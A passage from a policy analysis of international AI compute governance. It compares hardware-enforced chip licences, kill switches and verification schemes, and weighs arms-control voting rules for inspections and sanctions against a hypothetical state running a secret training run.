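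They suggest two more safeguards against secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they are running, though a government could claim that some chips were lost and could not report. Each state could also keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. This would prevent the conflicting orders that a dishonest holder of a split key can help produce. The second safeguard seems better because it does not depend on finding every chip, but the details still need research.

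Another option is a baseline, a set of computations that chips always allow, even after a licence or the rules have expired. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline could cover any work done on too few chips to be dangerous, along with specific tasks that the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a model they consider safe. In the June negotiation, a lockdown with a baseline would stop only new development, and the hospitals' models would keep running. A, B and C could then threaten a lockdown more credibly, because it would do them less harm.

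A baseline is difficult to get right because nobody can force owners to update it. If the limit is too high, E can do dangerous work during a lockdown, and if it is too low, the baseline protects hardly anyone. The authorities may approve a model that looks safe but turns out to be dangerous years later, and they could not withdraw the approval. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely, even if its everyday uses of AI continued.

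States worried about future abuse could allow only changes that loosen the rules. The simplest way is to let owners decide whether to install each update, since they will install only those that give them more freedom. No later version could then force E's chips to report to A. But the states could not lower the cap after January's discovery or make owners install a repair if the first version had a flaw.

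This arrangement, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, makes more sense if the first rules are very strict. After a serious accident, for example, the states might ban all large computations and then permit particular kinds as they gathered evidence that those kinds were safe. A veto would then preserve the ban, and E would need the others' consent to do anything new. The ban would still become less effective over time, because better training methods would make computations below the size limit more dangerous.

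Finally, the states could accept that any one of them may halt AI development. If the technology could endanger everyone, there is a reasonable case for requiring everyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if the veto applied only to chips for research and development, while the chips that run finished models followed a baseline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists modifying existing chips so they are useful only for running models as one way to separate the two. That would require firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences.

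A universal veto nearly rules out missed actions, since any state that suspects a breach can stop the chips. But a state can use the veto for reasons unrelated to safety. If D has no AI industry, a halt would do it little harm, and it could demand payment for its signature every three months.

### A state that has escaped the rules

The most serious danger in Aarne and Petrie's analysis is that one state frees many of its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign anything. If the other states needed its signature to keep their chips running, it could shut down their AI industries while its own carried on.

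A majority extension prevents the shutdown, because A, B, C and D can extend the old rules without E. But under those rules they still can't raise the cap on their own chips to catch up with E or install a repair for the flaw that E found, because both need E's signature. E would be the only state able to train as it liked. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make the agreement unacceptable to important states.

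A 4-of-5 rule for changes would solve the problem, but it would let any four states impose changes on the fifth. The states could let four of them sign repairs and require all five for new rules. That would work only if they could tell repairs from new rules, and a new restriction could easily pass for a repair. They might ask independent engineers to decide, but then the engineers would become controllers too.

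### Why verification alone may last longer

The states could use guarantee processors only for reporting. The chips would then do nothing to prevent a breach, but each state could see whether the others were keeping to the rules and respond if one stopped. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with built-in enforcement, and support this with a simple model of two rivals.

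Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one breaks it, both start racing, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability c. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability w, and winning is worth V. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as:

V × (1 − c) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie take V to be at most 1.5 and c to be at least 0.1. They base the figure for c partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With those values, the agreement holds if w is below 0.74.

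Under verification alone, the other state can start racing as soon as it detects the breach, so w stays close to 0.5. The left side is then about 0.68, and cheating isn't worthwhile. With built-in rules, the other state's chips stay locked while it looks for a way to free them, and the cheating state builds a lead. If that lead raises w to 0.8, the left side is 1.08 and cheating is worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, w must stay below 0.56. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. With w at 0.7 and their other values, cheating is worth 0.95. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the value of cheating rises to 1.03 and the agreement fails. The model is good evidence that the speed of response matters, but not that a particular treaty would hold.

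If an agreement relies on verification alone, each state has many unrestricted chips, so a breakdown can start an all-out race overnight. With rules built into the chips, a state that can make its own chips can leave the agreement only gradually, by producing new ones without guarantee processors, so the others have time to react. Built-in rules would also be safer if breaking the agreement for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025.

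Verification also changes who can block a response. A, B, C and D can each impose sanctions or resume their own research without E's signature or one another's, so A could respond to a breach that the others believe did not happen.

### Two ways to deter withdrawal

A state can also escape an agreement by leaving it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. That state might not cooperate, so the notes to the draft mention stronger measures that the treaty's members could add.

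Scher and colleagues mention several options that the draft itself does not include. Under a system of mutual kill switches, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's large chip clusters, and either side could permanently shut off the other's. Under a multi-party licence, all new AI chips would need continuing approval from several parties, and the others could stop approving the chips of a country that withdrew. Important data centres could also be placed in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

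With kill switches, the chips run unless someone disables them. Each side can do this alone, so no one can veto enforcement, but nobody checks whether the accusation is true. The damage is also permanent, so wrongly disabling chips is no longer much easier to repair than failing to disable them when necessary.

Fear of retaliation would restrain both sides. Striking first would not protect A, because E could strike back using only its key, which does not depend on E's clusters. The restraint is weaker if one side has far fewer chips to lose, and it disappears if one side has made its own clusters immune. A switch that waits for a stop signal also has the weakness that Petrie and colleagues identify.

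An expiring licence reverses the default, so a departing state's chips stop working unless other states keep signing renewals. Those states can restore the chips if it returns, and they can first let the licence lapse briefly as a warning. However, the licence would cover only new chips, and the signers could ask for something in return at every renewal.

With five states, the error rates from the voting example show how much the choice matters. Each state other than E recognises a real breach 90% of the time and believes a false alarm 10% of the time. E always supports its own chips.

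| Arrangement | Chance of stopping E: real breach | Chance of stopping E: false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any other state can use a kill switch | 99.99% | 34% |
| Licence needs three of the other four states | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| Licence needs three of all five, including E | 94.8% | 0.4% |

Both figures for kill switches are based on the assumption that a state acts whenever it believes there is a breach, so fear of retaliation would lower them. Even so, giving each state a permanent switch is hard to justify when a licence that excludes E's own signature stops nearly as many breaches, with fewer mistakes, and can be reversed.

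Other proposals disagree on which method to use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. Only one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, includes both.

### How ready the hardware is

Nobody could introduce these licences soon. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Off switches inside chips and licences enforced by hardware were in the second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Barnett and colleagues were more favourable in 2025, giving their highest rating to a group of data-centre controls that included kill switches.

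Ansari rates multi-party cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, the lowest category. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not settled who should sign, how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signer does not respond. The default for a missing response can decide whether a run stops, as the case of D's silence shows. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because many states would object to giving anyone that power over their chips. Several researchers have suggested dividing the power among governments, but none has published a detailed design.

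Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. If they had started in April 2026, widespread deployment would come between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins work to displace the old ones in frontier development. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks achievable for chips with built-in guarantee processors.

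They also describe faster options. Engineers could replace the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre with one that does the guarantee processor's work, or change the firmware of existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that enclosures that reveal tampering could be ready for existing data centres in one to three years. These measures would offer weaker protection than a new chip, though perhaps enough for an agreement that relies on verification and regular inspections.

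Some of the parts already exist in other forms. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the last 20 days of E's run would take 2,000 days. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to processor features.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed a way to slow a chip by degrees. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, and restricted its access to its memory. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. The changes would add very little circuitry.

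Some restrictions mainly slowed the reading of a user's request, and others mainly slowed the writing of the answer. This suggests that a chip could restrict some kinds of work and leave others almost untouched, as a baseline would require. But Ma and colleagues tested only the computations that finished models perform, not training runs, and they have not built the circuits. If training slowed by the same 80%, E's last 20 days would take 100, giving the other states time to examine the evidence without shutting the site down.

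Older chips would remain a problem after the new ones arrived. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects chips without these features to stay in use for a substantial transition period. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measurements from outside the chip might cover some of them, but it is an open question whether such methods would work in every case. Where monitoring is inconclusive, they propose switching the hardware off and continuing to check that it stays off. For the next several years, stopping a run like E's would therefore depend on getting inspectors into the building and on who controls its power supply.

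## Votes of states before an inspection or sanction

Inspectors can enter a data centre in state E only if E lets them in. E may have promised in a treaty to admit them, but such promises come with conditions, and the main one is usually a vote of other states. Arms control treaties use several voting rules, which produce very different results when the states disagree.

### A council of two

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal to apply such rules to AI. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI.

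The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states may join later, though MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two. The council acts by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Each member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training and adjust the technical limits.

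Under the draft, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can start, an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve it in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The inspectors would therefore rule on runs that a well-funded university laboratory could carry out.

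### Easy to stop, hard to inspect

Suppose each inspector refuses 90% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones, the same error rates as in the voting example. A run goes ahead only if both inspectors approve it, so the pair lets through 1% of dangerous runs and blocks 19% of harmless ones. If the American inspector always approves American runs, the Chinese inspector alone decides on those runs, letting through 10% of the dangerous ones and blocking 10% of the harmless ones.

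An inspector could also refuse to sign in order to slow a competitor. The United States and China can each respond to the other's refusals with their own, which should restrain them both. A company in a third country would need both signatures too, but its government has no inspector who could refuse in return. The Technical Body may exempt whole categories of work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but either council member can veto an exemption.

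A state would not seek approval for a secret run, so the other states need a way to look for one. Any state party to the agreement may request a challenge inspection, which requires the council's approval by consensus. Once the council approves, the host state must give inspectors access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another state may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

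Suppose that A and E are the two members of the council. The draft requires both to agree before a declared run or an inspection can start. If A requests an inspection of the site in E on day ten and E votes no, the procedure ends and the secret run continues. A disagreement over a declared run, by contrast, prevents that run from starting.

The veto protects only the council's members and any state they choose to shield. If A and B form the council, they can order an inspection in E without E's vote. E must still approve the individual inspectors, but this need not give it a veto, because the states could agree in advance on the lists of approved inspectors that the Technical Body would keep. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

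How much A would learn from E's refusal depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose 5% of alarms are real and a guilty state always refuses. If innocent states refuse half the time, to protect commercial or military secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a real breach from 5% to 9.5%. If they refuse one request in ten, the chance rises to 34%. A refusal would therefore be stronger evidence of a breach if innocent states routinely accepted inspections.

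If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research without a vote. The draft does not limit this power to tightening the rules, though an emergency loosening is hard to imagine. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

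If a new training method weakened the old cap, as in the failed negotiation over chip rules, the Director-General could lower the cap the same day. E could then let the change lapse and start its run on day 31. It is unclear whether the Director-General could issue the same change again, which would make a temporary power permanent. A lower cap also would not stop a secret run that already exceeds the old one.

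The Technical Body can also pause a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. But each council member can veto the Body's decisions, so a member could apparently cancel a pause on its own territory. Declared work is therefore easiest to stop before it starts. The members also choose the Director-General and adopt the budget by consensus, so a single member could weaken the Body by blocking the appointment or the budget.

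### Acting alone

Even if the council is deadlocked, any member state may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so A would not have to prove what E intended.

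Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish a statement that identifies the target and the conditions under which the action will stop. The other states agree in advance not to retaliate against actions that meet these requirements.

The council then reviews whether the action was justified. But it reaches its findings by consensus, so if A is a member, A can block a finding against itself, even though it judged the evidence, ordered the attack and carried it out.

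These rules require more agreement for the milder step. E can veto an inspection, which might embarrass it and reveal a few secrets, but it has no vote on an air strike. If A cannot get inspectors in, it may have to choose between doing nothing and using force on weaker evidence than an inspection would have provided.

That evidence can be badly wrong. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) describes the missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the US-Israeli strikes in February 2026. A press investigation attributed the strike to outdated data that classified the site as military, although it had been a school for over a decade. Anyone who had recently visited the building would have seen the mistake.

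### Why the drafters chose these rules

Scher and colleagues argue that both the United States and China must find the agreement's terms acceptable, because no such agreement can work without them. Keeping the council small also makes the rules easier to update. They add that consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits, since neither government can loosen them alone. This is a good argument for requiring consensus on limits, which stay in place during a deadlock, but it doesn't apply to inspections, because a deadlock would block the inspection of a suspected state.

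They also expect each government to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and no state may interfere with another's satellites and other remote sensors. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. But they argue that checking what chips are doing requires physical access, which a veto on inspections denies.

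They justify Protective Actions by arguing that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Spelling out the conditions should make the threat more credible and misuse easier to recognise. They set deadlines in hours and days, hoping states will wait for a ruling before they attack. That may work when the council can rule, but A gains little by waiting if the suspect can veto the ruling.

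Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement. They say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is nearly the reverse of theirs.

### Chemical weapons: an inspection unless three-quarters object

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

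The convention's Executive Council has 41 members. It can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 states) vote to do so within 12 hours of the council receiving the request, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the state that made the request nor the suspected state takes part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 states can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it.

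The suspected state keeps some protection. It can cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation, and up to 108 hours may pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none appears to have done so since. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as "uncharted territory", two years after a gas attack in Douma, Syria, killed about 43 people. Inspectors did investigate attacks in Syria, but under special arrangements that governments and officials made.

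This voting rule is about as favourable to inspection as one can be, yet the power has gone unused, so a low threshold is evidently not enough. A state must also be willing to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have not invoked challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. An accuser also risks finding nothing, and the accused may respond by requesting an inspection of its own. The power did not deter Syria, though it might still deter some cheating.

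Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. The alarm at E's site would then lead to an inspection without A having to accuse anyone. This deals with the reluctance to accuse, but whoever sets the trigger decides where the inspectors go. If only 5% of alarms are real, 19 of every 20 automatic inspections will be at innocent sites. The states could reduce needless visits by asking for an explanation first and sending inspectors only if it doesn't account for the readings.

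Penalties under the convention require more support than inspections do. The member states can suspend a violator's rights by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. In 2023 they removed Russia from the Executive Council for the first time, according to FDD (2024), a hawkish think tank in Washington. FDD credits rules that let strong majorities overcome obstruction, but complains that the members had still imposed no consequences on Russia for using chemical weapons.

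### Nuclear tests: thirty approvals out of 51

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires more support for an inspection. Under the text published by the Department of Justice Canada, a state can request one based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, from its own satellites and sensors, or from both. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself. An Executive Council of 51 states must decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval requires at least 30 votes.

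As with chemical weapons, neither the accuser nor the suspect votes. But here a state that abstains or stays away helps the suspect. If both parties sit on the council, 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection without voting against it.

Once inspectors are at work, the default changes to continuing the inspection. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the council then has 72 hours to end the inspection by a majority of all members, or 26 votes. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, they stop unless two-thirds of the council objects. Drilling, among the most intrusive steps, needs 26 votes in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days.

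This divides the risks sensibly. The vote before anyone arrives protects a state that fears harassment. If a state fears obstruction instead, it knows that the suspect's friends cannot end the inspection merely by stalling. According to the copy of the treaty published by its organisation, the CTBTO, the council may also penalise abusive requests by suspending a state's right to request inspections or to serve on the council.

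Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks it from nine, including the United States, China and Russia. Much of the monitoring network operates anyway, so other states may well detect a test, but they have no right under the treaty to inspect the site.

### The Security Council and the Baruch Plan

The AI draft and both arms control treaties allow states to take serious cases to the United Nations. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. It can still vote on sanctions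 or force, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council have cast roughly 300 vetoes since 1946, and they can use them to end an investigation as well as to prevent a punishment. In 2015 the council created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017, and the team closed. Like an operating licence, the mandate expired unless it was renewed, but here expiry helped the government under investigation.

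Seven months later, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's own staff assign blame. Russia opposed this too, but it has no veto there. The investigation could therefore resume in a different body, but sanctions that bind all states still needed Russia's consent.

On 14 June 1946 the United States delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect the rest and punish violators. He wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but his proposal would have removed the veto only for atomic energy.

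The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, whereas Baruch's plan let the Americans keep them until the controls were working. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

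Most of the states on the commission were friendly to the United States, so the Soviet government had good reason to expect to lose votes in a body without vetoes. But it was already working on a bomb and objected to much else in the plan, so the plan might have failed under any voting rule.

States that want to avoid a veto can also negotiate without the states that hold one. In 2007 a group of governments left the deadlocked UN talks on cluster munitions and started their own talks that allowed voting. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty and argue that it has damaged the reputation of states that use these weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. Likewise, A, B, C and D could write a strict inspection treaty without E, but the treaty would give them no right to enter E's data centre.

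### What 128 agreements show

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University maintains a database of 128 arms control agreements, the oldest from 1817. In 2026 a small team coded all of them for access (the authority to inspect), recourse (the ability to contest a finding) and burden (the weight of reporting and other duties). Access and burden tended to rise together, while recourse lagged behind. Two-party agreements had more inspection and heavier duties than agreements with more parties, which gave weaker powers to inspect and left more room for consultation.

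The team produced this work at a hackathon where, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, participants had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. The coding records which mechanisms a treaty contains, but not whether anyone has used them or against whom. For example, the right to a chemical challenge inspection counts as access even though nobody has exercised it.

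Other teams working with the same database found similar patterns. Wan and colleagues report that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements have no oversight. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms and found that states in two-party agreements inspect each other directly in 58 of 61 cases. In wider agreements, an international body inspects almost half the time. Such bodies are also responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspect, perhaps because an accusation is more believable when it doesn't come from a rival.

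*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to features such as depth of access and automatic inspections. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest, at 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has well over a hundred members, scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry, since each side had equal reason and ability to demand access to the other.

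These scores do not show that adding a third state weakens inspections. Many of the strongest two-party treaties are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so the rivalry between them may explain much of the pattern. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had seven states on its two sides, scored 49, among the highest. The scores also depend on weights that the team chose.

Judging by the voting rules, another explanation is that two-party treaties often need no vote. Under New START, the last of the US-Russian nuclear treaties, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year without a council's approval, and the quota limited harassment. Scher and colleagues already cap inspections at 20 a year in each country, so they could drop the vote and rely on that cap to limit harassment.

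An inspection quota can't force a state to admit inspectors. Russia barred American New START inspectors from its sites in August 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. But the United States knew at once that Russia had broken off inspections. By contrast, when a state lawfully vetoes an inspection request, other states can't accuse it of breaking the agreement.

### The rules applied to E

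Suppose A asks for an inspection on day ten and E opposes it. B, C and D each still misjudge the evidence one time in ten. When scaled down to five states, the test-ban and Security Council rules both require three approvals, and the chemical weapons rule requires four objections to stop an inspection.

| Rule | Chance of inspection: real breach | Chance of inspection: false alarm |
|---|---|---|
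| Consensus of A and E | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus of A and B | 90% | 10% |
| Security Council rule, E has a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Security Council rule, only A and B have vetoes | 89% | 1.9% |
| Test-ban rule, A and E do not vote | 73% | 0.1% |
| Chemical weapons rule, A and E do not vote | 100% | 100% |
| Quota, no vote | 100% | 100% |

The test-ban rule works worse here than in a council of 51. With A and E excluded, B, C and D must all approve, so D can block the inspection alone to protect its chip sales. On the full council, E would need 20 states like D to block it. A small group should set the threshold as a share of the states that vote. If two of B, C and D were enough, the two figures would rise to 97% and 2.8%.

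Under the chemical weapons rule, four states must object to block an inspection, but only three may vote, so every inspection that A requests goes ahead. This would be reckless for a pause but is tolerable for an inspection, because a needless visit harms E far less than a needless shutdown, provided the inspectors protect E's secrets. Combined with a quota of perhaps four requests a year for each state, the rule would let A investigate its strongest suspicions without letting it harass E every week.

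The timetables matter as much as the votes. Under the AI draft, E would have to admit inspectors by day 11 if the council agreed on day 10. Under the test-ban rules, the council would vote by day 14 and the inspectors would reach the country by day 16, but their progress report might not arrive until day 39, nine days after the run had finished. Inspectors can look for traces of a nuclear explosion weeks later, but a finished model can be in another country by then. An AI treaty would therefore need a first report within a day or two of the inspectors' entry.

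Even a prompt report wouldn't stop the run. Suppose the inspectors confirm the breach on day 13. If A and E form the council, E can veto the finding and any call for sanctions. Under rules like those of the two arms control treaties, the other states could suspend E's membership rights, recommend sanctions and write to the Security Council, but trade sanctions rarely change a government's policy within the 17 days left. To stop the run in time, the states would need a separate power to pause the chips. They could let any one state start an inspection but require three of the five to order a pause, so that A could have its suspicions checked but couldn't pause the chips alone.

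## Rules that keep one refusal from stopping action

E could veto an inspection or a finding because nothing happens unless the council agrees. One remedy is to reverse the vote, so that a proposal takes effect unless enough members reject it. Governments have used reversed votes for sanctions on Iran, trade rulings and fines for budget deficits. In all three cases, the rule changed the vote as its drafters intended, but states found other ways to block action.

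### A veto that restores sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with Germany and the Security Council's five permanent members to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, therefore included a "snapback".

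Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, explains the steps. A party that suspects "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it. If that fails, the party notifies the Council, which then has 30 days to vote on continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposes continuing it within 10 days, the Council's president must do so. The old sanctions return automatically unless the proposal passes in time, with at least nine votes and no veto.

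Any one of the five permanent members can normally block new sanctions, but under the snapback, any one of them can end the sanctions relief. Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". The result is close to a 1-of-5 rule, which in the voting example almost never missed a real breach but acted on 41% of false alarms.

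John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected that the precedent could be used to defeat America's own veto. Sievers and Daws reply that any permanent member could have vetoed Resolution 2231 and could veto any later resolution that copied it. This is a good answer to Bolton but less encouraging for AI enforcement, because the permanent members gave up a veto that would have protected Iran, whereas E would have to accept a snapback against itself.

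The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had withdrawn only from a non-binding political arrangement and still had its rights under the resolution. Most of the Council dismissed the argument and denied that the United States had the right to start the process. These members could not have vetoed the result, but the sanctions did not return.

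### The snapback of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to Axios' *Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure* (2025). Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that this was the first such finding in 20 years and that Iran immediately announced another enrichment site.

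Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States struck nuclear sites on 22 June and brokered a ceasefire two days later, according to Iran International. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors lost access to the nuclear sites.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August. They wrote that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Security Council Report notes that acting by the end of August ensured the process would finish before Russia took the Council's presidency in October. A hostile president could have delayed the vote or disputed the notice.

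The deadline did have some effect on Iran, which signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September on resuming inspections. But the agreement set no dates for Iran to act, and nobody could have verified compliance before the thirty days ran out, so the Europeans went ahead.

The Council voted on 19 September on continuing sanctions relief for Iran. Four members were in favour, nine were against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The proposal needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

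If the same nine states had proposed new sanctions in the usual way, they would have had enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. The snapback therefore let the majority prevail in this case, but it would also have worked if France had been the only state in favor of restoring sanctions.

Russia and China rejected the result. Russia's delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia argued that the Europeans had not exhausted the joint commission's procedure, while Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. Iran claimed that the Europeans had lost the right to use the snapback by breaking the deal themselves.

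### Sanctions that nobody monitors

Most Council members hold that the sanctions are in force, and the EU restored its own measures within days. Russia and China maintain that all UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire.

The snapback also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions, but the committee decides by consensus. By June 2026 it had held no meetings, though it had let through 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It had not approved its own reports, an update to the list of targets or the eight experts nominated to monitor the sanctions, apparently because Russia and China objected.

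The dispute then spread to committees that have nothing to do with Iran. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as a package, and Russia and China refused any package that included the Iran committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls the resulting gap the longest since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979. The Council's presidents did only the missing chairs' most urgent work. A working group on children in armed conflict, already delayed by a similar dispute in 2025, had a backlog of seven reports. By August the deadlock had lasted eight months, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

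On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. On 17 September, the two countries vetoed a one-year renewal of the expert panel's mandate, although eleven Council members had voted for it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel had never had any members. The United States accused Russia and China of trying to hide their own dealings with Iran.

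The US delegation said it would now focus on getting a chair appointed and updating the list of targets, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by October the US was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. Several governments had already set up a similar team for the North Korea sanctions after Russia ended UN monitoring of them in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept its findings.

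The snapback worked as a voting rule but has not brought Iran back into compliance. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA after the sanctions returned. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the sanctions, because the bombing had already disrupted inspections. The procedure would also be too slow for the training run in E. A 30-day notice given on day 10 would expire on day 40, 10 days after the run had finished.

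### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone objects

Before 1995, a ruling in an international trade dispute took effect only if all member governments accepted it, including the one that had lost. Since then, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have adopted a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. They have never rejected a ruling this way. The same rule applies to permission to retaliate, so a government that ignores a ruling cannot veto the tariffs that the winner imposes in response.

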